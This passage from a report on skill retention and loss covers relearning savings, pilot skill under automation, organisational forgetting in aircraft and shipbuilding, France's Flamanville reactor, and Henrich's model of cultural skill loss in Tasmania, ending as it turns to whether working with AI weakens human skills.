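People usually relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the difference "savings", and they often express it as the share of the original effort that the learner is spared. Tatel describes an early example by Swift, who published the results in 1906. Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained in 11 days. His savings were therefore

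(50 − 11) / 50 = 78 per cent.

*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports a retest of Denis Cousineau, a co-author, on a task he had practiced 22 years earlier. In 1998 and 1999, he had spent most of 74 one-hour sessions searching a screen for unfamiliar symbols, circles with spokes. At the retest, his response times started at about the level of his twelfth search session and soon approached his old best. The extra time he needed for each additional symbol on the screen was close to his old best from the start. He did much worse with a new set of symbols, which he had to learn to search for, so he had retained more than a general skill at such tests.

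Cousineau was only one person, and the task was narrow. He had not practised searching for the symbols, but he had occasionally seen them while preparing publications. Maxcey and colleagues also tested Richard Atkinson on lists of adjectives he had learned for his doctorate 67 years earlier. He relearned the words faster in their original order than in a scrambled one, without realising he had learned them before. The researchers describe this result as anecdotal, and it is hard to see how anyone could run a large experiment with such a long gap.

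Savings, the reduction in time needed to relearn a skill, are the most encouraging part of this research for anyone hoping to restore a lost capability. A former radiologist might need only a fraction of her original training to become competent again, even after many years, but people who never learned the skill don't have this advantage.

They also make it harder to measure how much people have forgotten. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who comes back after a long break and takes ten putts. The first misses by more than two feet, but the other nine stop within six inches of the hole. If the researchers publish only the average, the golfer will seem to have forgotten very little, because most of the score reflects what he relearned during the test. Tatel used the first attempt wherever he could, but many studies did not report it separately.

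In 378 of the 1,352 results in his data, people did better after the gap than before it, which is a clear sign of a problem. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer, and people don't normally get better at something by not doing it. Some had probably relearned the task during the test, and others may have practised without telling anyone or slowed down to avoid mistakes, so the true losses are probably larger than the averages. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* therefore warns that definitive answers on how much skill survives disuse "remain elusive".

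Being rusty at first matters more for some tasks than others. A returning cyclist can wobble for a few minutes without much harm, but a patient whose heart has stopped may not survive a rescuer's first poor attempts at resuscitation.

### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots are a good test of what happens to experts, because they have long experience and automation now does much of their work. The autopilot moves the controls, and a computer follows the planned route and works out when to turn or descend. Pilots still supervise the flight, but many rarely fly by hand without these aids.

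In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without any flying. They had retained their hand-eye skills well, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern among working pilots. They put sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours, in a simulator and removed the automation a piece at a time. Only two said they ever practised with all the main aids switched off, but the pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well. When they arrived at the airport without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer, they strayed off course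 in only one of 48 assignments, though they missed more of their speeds and altitudes.

The pilots had much more difficulty keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the computer, almost all could still tune it and fly to a radio station. But seven of the sixteen missed the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers recorded. None had been practising this kind of navigation.

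The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. The pilots nearly always noticed a problem but often failed to identify it before it caused trouble. When an altimeter gave false readings, twelve of the sixteen pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. Pilots who said they had practised for puzzling readings did no better than the rest.

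Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that pilots can maintain a mental skill by following what the computer does, and lose it if they stop paying attention. But the evidence is weak, because there were only sixteen pilots and some people may be both less attentive and worse at navigating. The study also had no measurements from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft, so we can't tell exactly how much skill they had lost.

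Hand-eye skills may be easier to lose than these results suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying experience did.

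The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues mostly counted large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured pilots' average deviation from the approach path. A pilot could become noticeably less precise without making a dangerous mistake. Casner and colleagues also saw some rustiness in their pilots' handling and recommended more practice. Relying on long experience alone to preserve even a well-learned physical skill would be unwise.

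### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before doctors and programmers began to work with AI. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, but leave the operators to do whatever the designers can't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

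An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who has spent years monitoring the machine may have become a beginner again. He is likely to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual. He also has to work out whether the process is malfunctioning or he has misjudged his own actions.

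An operator who suddenly has to take over an automated plant is at a disadvantage even if he has forgotten nothing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and he has no time for that. He also cannot be expected to have watched closely all along, since even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.

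Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, but later studies of pilots support much of it. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Neither would fully prepare them for an unforeseen fault, so she thought they should also practise solving unfamiliar problems.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The people who supervised the first automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors could not be expected to have the same skills. A retired operator may relearn an old skill in a fraction of the time it first took, while a successor who never had it would need the full training. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

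## How quickly do firms and industries forget how to make things?

A firm can lose skill even if none of its workers forget anything, because workers leave and take what they know with them. Economists call the decline in a firm's productive experience organisational forgetting. It also happens when workers forget skills or routines fall out of use. Economists usually can't observe these losses directly, so they look at how much more work a firm needs to make the same product.

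### The learning curve

To measure what a firm has forgotten, researchers first need to know what it had learned. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the labour, materials and overheads needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. As Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explains, the eighth plane then takes only 80 per cent as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth only 80 per cent as much as the fiftieth. Costs drop steeply at first and then more slowly, since each doubling takes longer than the one before. Economists write this as

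labour per plane = A × E^θ

where E is experience, measured as the number of planes built so far, A is the labour that the first plane took, and θ is a negative number. For Wright's 20 per cent curve θ is about −0.32, because 2^−0.32 is 0.8.

According to Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, chemical and chip makers improve mostly because engineers fine-tune the process, whereas aircraft makers improve because workers get better by repeating their tasks. Gains from fine-tuning should last longer, because an adjusted machine stays adjusted when the engineer retires.

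Wright's curve leaves out forgetting. In this model, building a plane twenty years ago helps a firm today as much as building one last month, so a factory that had been closed for ten years would reopen as productive as when it closed.

### An airliner that became harder to build

Benkard tested this on the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984 and gave him labour records for nearly all of them. At first, the hours per plane followed the usual curve. Plane 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak with plane 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

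Demand for airliners was chaotic in those years, and Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard suspected that the firm had lost experience when production was slow. He adopted an equation that Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple had used for wartime shipyards:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + output last month

The number δ is the share of its experience that the firm keeps from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing and the equation reduces to Wright's curve. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96, a loss of 4 per cent a month, which leaves 0.96^12, or 61 per cent, of the original experience after a year. Allowing for forgetting explained more than three quarters of the variation that the ordinary learning curve left unexplained.

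Lockheed's way of managing its workforce probably made the loss of know-how worse. The firm laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them. Its agreement with the machinists' union let senior workers move into vacant jobs or displace junior colleagues, so a single opening might put as many as ten people into new positions. Because some assemblies took up to four weeks, a worker might also go a long time between repetitions of a task. Benkard couldn't tell from his data how much of the loss came from individuals forgetting and how much from people changing jobs.

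Lockheed also lost some of the benefit of its experience when it changed the product. In 1978 it began making a version with a shorter fuselage, in the same plants and on the same production line. Only about 70 per cent of its experience carried over, and Benkard estimates that the first of the new planes took 25 per cent more labour than another of the old ones would have. Anyone trying to revive an industry would probably have the same problem, since they will rarely want to make exactly what their predecessors made.

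### Slow production and five idle years

Benkard's equation has an odd consequence for a factory that produces at a steady rate. Each month it gains that month's output and loses 4 per cent of its experience, so its experience stops growing when the two are equal. That happens when

experience = monthly output / (1 − δ) = 25 × monthly output

The experience of a factory that built two planes a month would level off at the equivalent of 50 planes, however long the factory stayed open. If it cut production to one plane a month, its experience would gradually fall to 25. A country that kept a small production line going to preserve a skill would therefore preserve only part of it. The equation also helps explain why people overlooked forgetting for so long. Most early data came from military contracts with fairly steady output, and when output is steady, a firm that forgets has a learning curve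 much like any other, except that it flattens out.

Now suppose that the factory stopped altogether for five years. At a δ of 0.96, its experience would halve about every 17 months, and the amount left after 60 months would be

0.96^60 = 0.086, or about 9 per cent.

After allowing for forgetting, Benkard found that doubling a firm's experience cut labour by 35 to 40 per cent, compared with Wright's 20 per cent. Five idle years would halve that experience about three and a half times, so each plane would need roughly 4.6 to 6 times as much labour as before the stoppage. Plane 112 took a sixth of the labour of the first, so a five-year stoppage at that point would have raised the labour needed per plane almost to that of the first.

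The same equation gives a rough estimate of the recovery. If the factory could return to its old rate of production at once, it would have 44 per cent of its old experience after a year and about two thirds after two. But to reach that rate, it would have to find several times as many workers as it had before.

These calculations go well beyond Benkard's data. Lockheed never stopped production for close to five years, and nobody knows whether a firm would keep forgetting at the same rate. The decline might slow, because the people most likely to leave would already have gone. On the other hand, Lockheed kept its factories throughout, and Benkard's figures leave out the parts that subcontractors made, including the wings. A firm that closed for five years might lose its buildings and suppliers as well.

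### Was it forgetting at all?

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (2012) that ordinary disruptions explain much of what other economists had attributed to forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner while working at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, according to Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011).

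Kleiner and his colleagues looked first at strikes, when production workers are away but managers stay and fill in on the line. At both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. They took this as a sign that individual workers were out of practice but the organisation had lost no knowledge.

I don't think that is a strong test.

By Benkard's figures, a complete three-month stoppage would raise labour per plane by only 8 or 9 per cent, so a small, brief rise is roughly what he would have expected too. Workers also came back after a strike, but often did not after a layoff.

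Other evidence from Kleiner and his colleagues is more damaging to Benkard's finding. They built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages, and aircraft grounded for repairs. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may demand that the manufacturer strip parts from unfinished planes to fix them. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely, even when they rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. When they applied the model to the L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard had found. The L-1011 result is less secure, because they did not have Lockheed's records of parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure.

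If the concern is whether an industry can recover, a shortage of parts is only partly a rival explanation to forgetting. Suppliers that cut back during a slump may struggle to expand again, and the assembler then has trouble building planes even if its own workers are as good as ever. The industry has lost capability in this report's sense, whether or not anyone has forgotten anything.

### The Liberty ships

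A similar dispute concerns the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. The yards became much faster with practice, and economists have studied their learning ever since. In 1990 Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded that the yards also forgot very quickly. The physicist César Hidalgo's 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives their estimate as a loss of 15 to 25 per cent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would lose half its experience in two to four months.

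In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting than earlier estimates suggested. He concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo's book gives Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6 per cent a month, which is still substantial, so readers who know the result only from the book may miss how weak the evidence for any forgetting had become.

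Thompson's better data let him account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a less familiar or more complicated ship will need more hours, and an economist who treats all ships as identical will mistake this for forgetting. He also tried other forms of the learning curve and examined the effect of labour turnover.

Benkard's estimate of forgetting also fell once he accounted for a change in the product. When he assumed that all experience carried over to the new version of the L-1011, he got a δ of 0.952, which leaves 55 per cent of experience after a year. When he allowed for the differences between the two versions, δ rose to 0.960, which leaves 61 per cent. Estimates of rapid forgetting may therefore be too high, particularly if the product changed during the period studied.

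The dispute about monthly rates matters less over decades. Even if a firm lost only 3 per cent of its experience each month, it would have less than 3 per cent left after ten years. If the true rate in the shipyards was zero, those yards were still building ships, so the result gives little reason to expect that an industry would keep its knowledge after all its workers had retired.

### People who leave and people who forget

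Unlike these studies, *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) could follow individual workers, because Mississippi recorded which paramedic attended each ambulance call. David and Brachet calculated each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 calls to injured people between 1991 and 2005, and measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital.

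Ambulances are well suited to such a study because dispatchers send whichever one is close and available, and people who have just been in a car crash don't choose which one comes. In most businesses, the best workers may get the hardest jobs, or customers may choose the best firm, and either would distort the results.

The ambulance companies kept about 70 per cent of their experience from one quarter to the next, and only about 25 per cent over a year. David and Brachet found that, each quarter, the experience of paramedics who stayed kept about 77 per cent of its value to the company, while the experience of those who had left kept about 37 per cent. When a company replaced an average paramedic with a complete beginner, turnover accounted for about 62 per cent of the forgetting, and individual paramedics losing skill accounted for the other 38 per cent.

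The table compares the estimates, with the yearly figures calculated from the monthly or quarterly ones.

| Estimate | Product or service | Experience kept after one month | Experience kept after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 75 to 85% | 3 to 14% |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports it | Liberty ships | 94 to 97% | 48 to 69% |
| Thompson, if forgetting was zero | Liberty ships | 100% | 100% |
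| Benkard | Airliners | 96% | 61% |
| David and Brachet | Ambulance calls | 89% | 24% |

The ambulance companies forgot faster than Lockheed, but their performance suffered far less, because the damage depends on how much experience improves the work as well as on how fast it disappears. A paramedic with 50 per cent more experience saved only about 40 seconds on a call that lasted 36 minutes on average. On David and Brachet's estimates, a paramedic who lost three quarters of her experience would take about two minutes longer. Two minutes can matter to someone who is bleeding, but an aircraft maker that lost the same share of its experience would need more than twice the labour for every plane.

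How a firm can recover also depends on whether its skilled workers have left or are only out of practice, since rusty workers need less retraining than beginners. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, found that readmissions rose by 48 per cent in the first two months after American military surgeons returned from deployment, but the surgeons' performance returned to normal within six months. They also had the advantage of returning to hospitals that had kept running without them.

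### Suppliers and a reactor in Normandy

Large projects depend on many firms, and each of them can forget. Cottrill Research's *"Organizational Forgetting" and Supply Chains* describes a study of more than 2,700 quality improvements at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer, in which forgetting affected 16 per cent of the gains from learning by doing. A car maker can see when its suppliers are getting worse because it buys from them all the time, but the builder of a nuclear power station may not find out until it places its first order in years.

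France had built one of the largest fleets of nuclear reactors in the world, but after starting work on a reactor at Civaux in 1991, it did not start another at home for more than sixteen years. In December 2007 the electricity company EDF poured the first concrete for Flamanville 3, on the Normandy coast. EDF expected to spend 3.3 billion euros and finish in 2012. The reactor first supplied the grid in December 2024, twelve years late. In 2020 the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, put the construction cost at 3.3 times the original estimate after adjusting for inflation. EDF later raised its own figure again, to 13.2 billion euros in 2015 prices, excluding interest.

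The trouble started with basic building work. In 2008 the nuclear safety regulator made EDF suspend concrete pouring after inspectors found repeated mistakes in the steel reinforcement. The most expensive problems came later, with the pipes that carry steam out of the reactor building. EDF had promised to make them to such a high standard that its safety case could rule out a break, but nobody had properly passed this requirement on to the subcontractor that welded them. Some welds also had flaws that the first inspections missed. In 2019 the regulator told EDF to redo eight welds where the pipes pass through the containment wall. Workers could no longer easily reach these welds, and redoing them delayed the reactor by about three more years.

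Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, investigated the project for EDF and reported in 2019 that skills had been lost across the industry during the long gap. He was especially worried about welding. But the steam pipes suggest that a shortage of good welders was only part of the problem. EDF also needed supervisors who knew which requirements to pass on and inspectors who could recognise a bad weld. Collins would call this knowledge relational, and firms that work together regularly may hardly notice that they have it.

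Folz also blamed an unrealistic original budget and timetable, EDF's poor project management, and its decision to start building before it had finished enough of the detailed design. Other causes he named were the complexity of the EPR, a new type of reactor that French and German companies had developed together, and recent changes to the rules for nuclear pressure equipment. Nobody has worked out how much each of these added to the cost.

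Two reactors of the same type at Taishan, in southern China, allow a rough comparison with Flamanville. China was building many reactors at the time, so its builders and suppliers had plenty of recent practice, but the first Taishan reactor still took nearly nine years to reach the grid instead of the planned four or so. A lack of recent practice can therefore hardly explain all twelve years of Flamanville's delay. It might explain much of the seven or eight years beyond Taishan's overrun, but so might differences in regulation and management, or the Chinese team's chance to learn from mistakes already made in Europe.

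Continuous building had not made French reactors cheaper, either. In 2010 the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler argued that their cost had risen during the original programme even as the builders gained experience, which he called negative learning by doing. Figures that the Cour des comptes published in 2012 show a smaller increase, rather than the steep fall in cost that Wright found in aircraft. The later reactors were larger and more complex, which may have offset any savings from what the builders had learned.

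Some of the faults at Flamanville also had older causes. Parts of the reactor vessel were forged at Le Creusot from steel that contained too much carbon in places. Investigators found irregularities in the forge's records going back to the 1960s, so its standards were already lax when France was still building reactors one after another.

Rebuilding the lost skills has meant training people before there is enough work for them. In 2022 EDF and other local employers opened a welding school near Cherbourg, not far from Flamanville. Trainees at the school practise in mock-ups of the cramped spaces they will work in on site. Folz had also recommended a stable, long-term programme of new reactors, because firms would have little reason to hire and train people for a single order.

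## Can a whole society lose a skill that it needs?

France's reactor builders had fallen out of practice by 2007, but builders in China had not. A firm that has lost a skill can often hire people who still have it, but an isolated society has no outsiders to hire. The whole world would have the same problem if every country handed the same kind of work to AI at about the same time.

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) argued that an isolated society can lose a useful skill when too few people are learning from one another, even if its members keep practising and teaching it.

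### Copying the best net-maker

Henrich imagines N people who all practise a skill, such as making nets, and can all see one another's work. Each learner tries to imitate the best net-maker. Most end up less skilled than she is, because they see only what she does and have to guess the rest. A few end up more skilled, through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

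Two numbers describe how well learners copy a teacher. The first, α, is how far the most common result falls below the teacher's skill, so it is large for skills that are hard to copy. The second, β, measures how widely the learners' results spread. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side.

The best of N people is ahead of the average by about β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying her instead of an average person therefore gives the next generation a head start of that size. But the learners lose some of it, because on average they finish α − 0.577β below her. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant, and it appears because the long tail pulls the average above the most common result.) Putting the two together gives

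change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Suppose that β is 1, α is 8 and 1,000 people practise the skill. The best of them is 6.9 units above the average, and her imitators finish an average of 7.4 units below her, so the average falls by half a unit. With 4,000 people, the best would be 8.3 units above the average, and the average would rise by 0.9 units.

Skill holds steady when the gain and the loss cancel out, which happens when

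N = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The table shows this minimum number of practitioners for four skills and what happens to each skill in a large and a small population when β is 1.

| α/β | People needed to hold the skill steady | Change per generation with 4,000 people | Change per generation with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87 | +2.48 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
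| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

Each one-unit increase in α/β multiplies the population needed to maintain the skill by about 2.7. When α/β is 7, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher, but a population of 616 is still enough because a learner who does may surpass her by a wide margin.

A large spread of results helps because people who each misunderstand the teacher in their own way occasionally stumble on an improvement, which never happens when everyone makes the same mistakes.

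### Why the hardest skills go first

In the table, if a population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the simpler skill (α/β of 7), though more slowly, but start to get worse at the more complicated one (α/β of 8). So a shrinking society could improve its simple tools while losing its complicated ones.

Henrich gives the example of the bone-tipped arrows made in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and a small mistake in straightening the shaft or fixing the feathers could ruin it. Small mistakes matter less in a throwing club, and someone who has never seen one made can probably work out how to make it.

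A talented person might occasionally reinvent the better tool, but in the model the improvement doesn't last because her pupils cannot copy her well enough. Skill would fall forever under the formula alone, but Henrich assumes that people eventually switch to a simpler tool that a population of their size can sustain.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People had lived there for more than 20,000 years when rising seas covered the land bridge to mainland Australia, between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The strait that formed is now about 200 kilometres wide, and the Tasmanians apparently had no contact with the mainland until Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century.

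By then, according to Henrich, their toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and fitted cloaks of possum skin. Archaeologists have also found signs of decline on the island. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. Three thousand years later there was one for every fifteen, and bone tools then disappeared altogether. Over the same period the Tasmanians' stone tools became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that people keep improving their simpler skills.

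Henrich uses an estimate of about 4,000 people living in Tasmania when Europeans arrived, though he notes that it may be low. He assumes that men and women learned different skills and excludes children, which leaves about 1,000 people learning any one skill. Excluding the oldest adults as well leaves 800.

Henrich rejects the idea of a "slow strangulation of the mind", a phrase from the archaeologist Rhys Jones, whose excavations supplied much of this evidence. In Henrich's model, people everywhere have the same abilities, and societies differ only in how many people each learner can learn from.

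Parts of the record are disputed. Henrich thought that the Tasmanians stopped catching fish about 3,800 years ago, but he acknowledged a rival explanation, that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. He also accepted that an old claim that the Tasmanians couldn't make fire was probably wrong, at least for some groups. And nobody knows whether they ever had many of the tools on his list. Henrich replies that never taking up fishing would be just as puzzling for islanders in a cool climate as giving it up. That may be so, but if the Tasmanians never had a skill, their case is not evidence of how societies lose one.

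### Did the Tasmanians need those tools?

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up certain tools for good reasons. Seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish, for example, and grease and ochre may have kept out the cold and wet better than clothes. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their environment, and that environment explains the differences between hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does.

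Henrich had tried to answer this kind of objection by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is ten degrees further south and has a similar windy, maritime climate. The people there also hunted seals and gathered shellfish, but they had bows, nets, harpoons, sewn skin clothing and bark canoes. There were at least twice as many of them, and they had kept in touch with larger groups to the north. If the climate had made such things useless in Tasmania, it should have done the same in Tierra del Fuego.

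His other comparison is weaker. The Tiwi lived on two islands off the north coast of Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Their tools for getting food were about as simple as the Tasmanians', which Henrich attributes to their small population of about 5,500. But the Tiwi lived in the tropics, where hunter-gatherers tend to have simpler tools anyway.

### Objections to the model

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object to the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner. Field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, or did whatever most people did, population size would not affect their skill.

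Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that children usually learn from their parents first and then from someone better if they can find one. The Aka of central Africa say they learned most of their skills from a parent, but Aka boys learn to hunt from great elephant hunters. Henrich had also tried a version of the model in which people sometimes copy the best practitioner and otherwise copy their parents. Skill then changed more slowly, but the minimum number of people stayed the same. However, that version assumes that children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents, which is optimistic for a skill that is supposed to be hard to copy.

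Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people can make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising more. Even if their skill declines, they need not abandon the tool. A village that used to net 100 fish a day and now nets 90 may have fewer people to feed, and will probably keep its nets. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools stop working entirely when people lose part of the skill behind them. Hunters who forget how to make bowstrings cannot use their bows, and they soon have no reason to remember how to make arrows.

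The archaeological objection is harder to answer. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after they gave up bone points, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining and trading ochre, and handing down a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. All of these skills were probably harder to learn. The two sides also disagree about the boats, which Henrich calls crude rafts and his critics call seaworthy canoes.

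Henrich and colleagues say in a footnote that everything people used the bone tools for has to be considered. An awl is easy to make, but the warm clothing people may have sewn with it is not. They otherwise left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. They are right that a model can be sound even if its first example is not. But Tasmania was the best-known case of a real society losing skills in this way, and without it the historical evidence is thin.

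### Headcounts and connections

If Henrich is right, larger populations should have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested this against at least one other explanation, and only two supported it. One of the two, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), compared 40 farming and herding peoples and found that the larger ones had more tools and more complex ones. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food seems to predict their tools better than population size does. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) cites a later count by Collard in which more than two thirds of the tests failed to support an effect of population size.

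Henrich and colleagues object that these tests mostly used the wrong number. In the model, N is the number of people who learn from one another, so a headcount of one group can be far too low if the group trades and marries with its neighbours. Several of the studies treated the Hupa, Karuk and Yurok of northern California as separate populations, even though all three used the same shell money. The headcounts were also doubtful. For one Californian people, the source behind most of these studies gives 360, while another gives 3,900. Errors that large could easily hide a real effect, but they aren't evidence of one.

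In 2015, Ryan Baldini, another anthropologist, used a model that separated population size from the number of people each learner can observe. In the long run, population size usually mattered much less than how many people each learner could observe and how accurately they copied. This amends Henrich's argument more than it refutes it, since he had defined N as a pool of people in contact with one another. So a thousand practitioners who never meet may be little better off than a few dozen.

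Experiments support the mechanism. In one that Henrich and colleagues describe, researchers showed groups of volunteers how to make a simple tool that earned a small reward and a complex one that earned more. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and permanently lose the complex one. The volunteers could choose whom to copy, so the result does not depend on everyone imitating the best. The anthropologist Adrian Bell estimated α and β for a real craft by measuring the work of women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. His estimates suggested that such a skill could plausibly decline if the teachers weren't good enough. Neither study shows what happened in Tasmania, but together they make it likely that small, isolated groups sometimes lose skills in the way Henrich describes.

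### Kayaks in northwest Greenland

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwestern Greenland are the most northerly indigenous people in the world. They were living in isolation when Europeans first met them in 1818. According to *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent, 2016), they had by then lost kayaks and bows and arrows, which are important for hunting in the Arctic.

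The Inughuit relearned their lost skills from other Inuit. In the early 1860s, a party of migrants from Baffin Island, led by a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq, reached them after a journey of several years. The newcomers still knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and they taught the Inughuit. The explorer Knud Rasmussen later wrote down the memories of Merqusaq, who had made the journey in his youth.

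The reason the Inughuit had lost these things is less certain. A popular explanation is that an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to make them, but it is usually dated to the 1820s, which is too late if the kayaks had disappeared by 1818. Driftwood was scarce, and kayaks may also have been less useful in colder periods, when there was less open water.

The Inughuit went without kayaks for more than forty years after 1818, then learned from visitors how to make them. This fits the argument in *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) that people adapt to places like the Arctic by learning from one another and could not do it by intelligence alone.

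Recovery seems to be slower when there is nobody to ask. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who worked in Melanesia in the early twentieth century and reported that people in the Banks Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had forgotten how to make canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island were making them again, but the new canoes were cruder and could not safely leave the island group. In the neighbouring Torres Islands, people still had only flimsy bamboo craft when Rivers visited. Henrich admits that these reports are not detailed enough to show why the canoes disappeared.

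If a society lost a skill to AI, a country or community that still did the work without AI could teach it again, much as the Baffin Island migrants did. Even a small community could supply the teachers, as long as it could keep up the skill itself.

### How many practitioners does a profession need?

The figures in the table are not reliable targets for a modern profession, because researchers have not measured α and β for work such as reading medical scans or running a chemical plant, and a small error in their ratio makes a big difference to the answer. By Henrich's formula, the sixty or so good designers of American nuclear weapons could have sustained only skills with an α/β below about 4.7, which seems low for a craft that took ten years to learn. They presumably kept their skills because they worked closely together and could use explosive tests to correct their mistakes.

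The formula suggests that a large profession can shrink considerably without much harm. Because N enters as a logarithm, each halving of the number of practitioners reduces the skill gained per generation by the same amount, about 0.69β. If a profession with 40,000 members had a skill with an α/β of 8, it could lose nine tenths of them and still be improving. One or two more halvings would then turn improvement into decline, even though the earlier losses had seemed to do little harm.

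Modern professions also make skills easier to copy through textbooks, schools and recordings, which all reduce α. Even a modest reduction makes a large difference. If better teaching brought α/β down from 9 to 7, the profession would need 616 people instead of 4,550. Recordings can also raise N, since trainees can watch a surgeon in another country, or one who has died. But recordings help only with the part of the skill that a learner can pick up from them. Written sources have the same limit, which is why the physicists who tried to build a TEA laser from them failed.

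Standard teaching may also have a drawback. If every trainee follows the same course, they will make fewer mistakes (lower α) but also vary less (lower β). If both fell by half, their ratio would not change, and the profession would need as many people as before, though any decline would be half as fast.

It might be better to concentrate a shrinking profession in a few places than to spread it thinly. Vaesen and colleagues note that specialisation leaves fewer people practising each skill but usually makes a society's skills more complex, because specialists have more time to practise. Fifty radiologists in two busy hospitals would each see more cases than fifty scattered among hospitals where AI read most of the scans, and trainees could watch the best of them at work.

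The decline that Henrich describes is also slow. Bone tools took thousands of years to disappear from Rocky Cape. In thirty years, about one generation of practitioners, a profession that kept training people would probably lose little skill merely because it was small. The greater danger is that it stops training them. Henrich assumes that every generation wants to learn and gets to practise, which was a safe assumption for people who depended on their own tools. But employers who have an AI to do the work may not pay anyone to learn it. Economic models of AI such as Ide's address this problem more directly.

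## Does working with AI weaken the skills of the people who use it?

Most people who work with AI still do part of the job themselves. Researchers have begun to test whether these people's skills suffer, usually by taking the AI away and watching how they manage.

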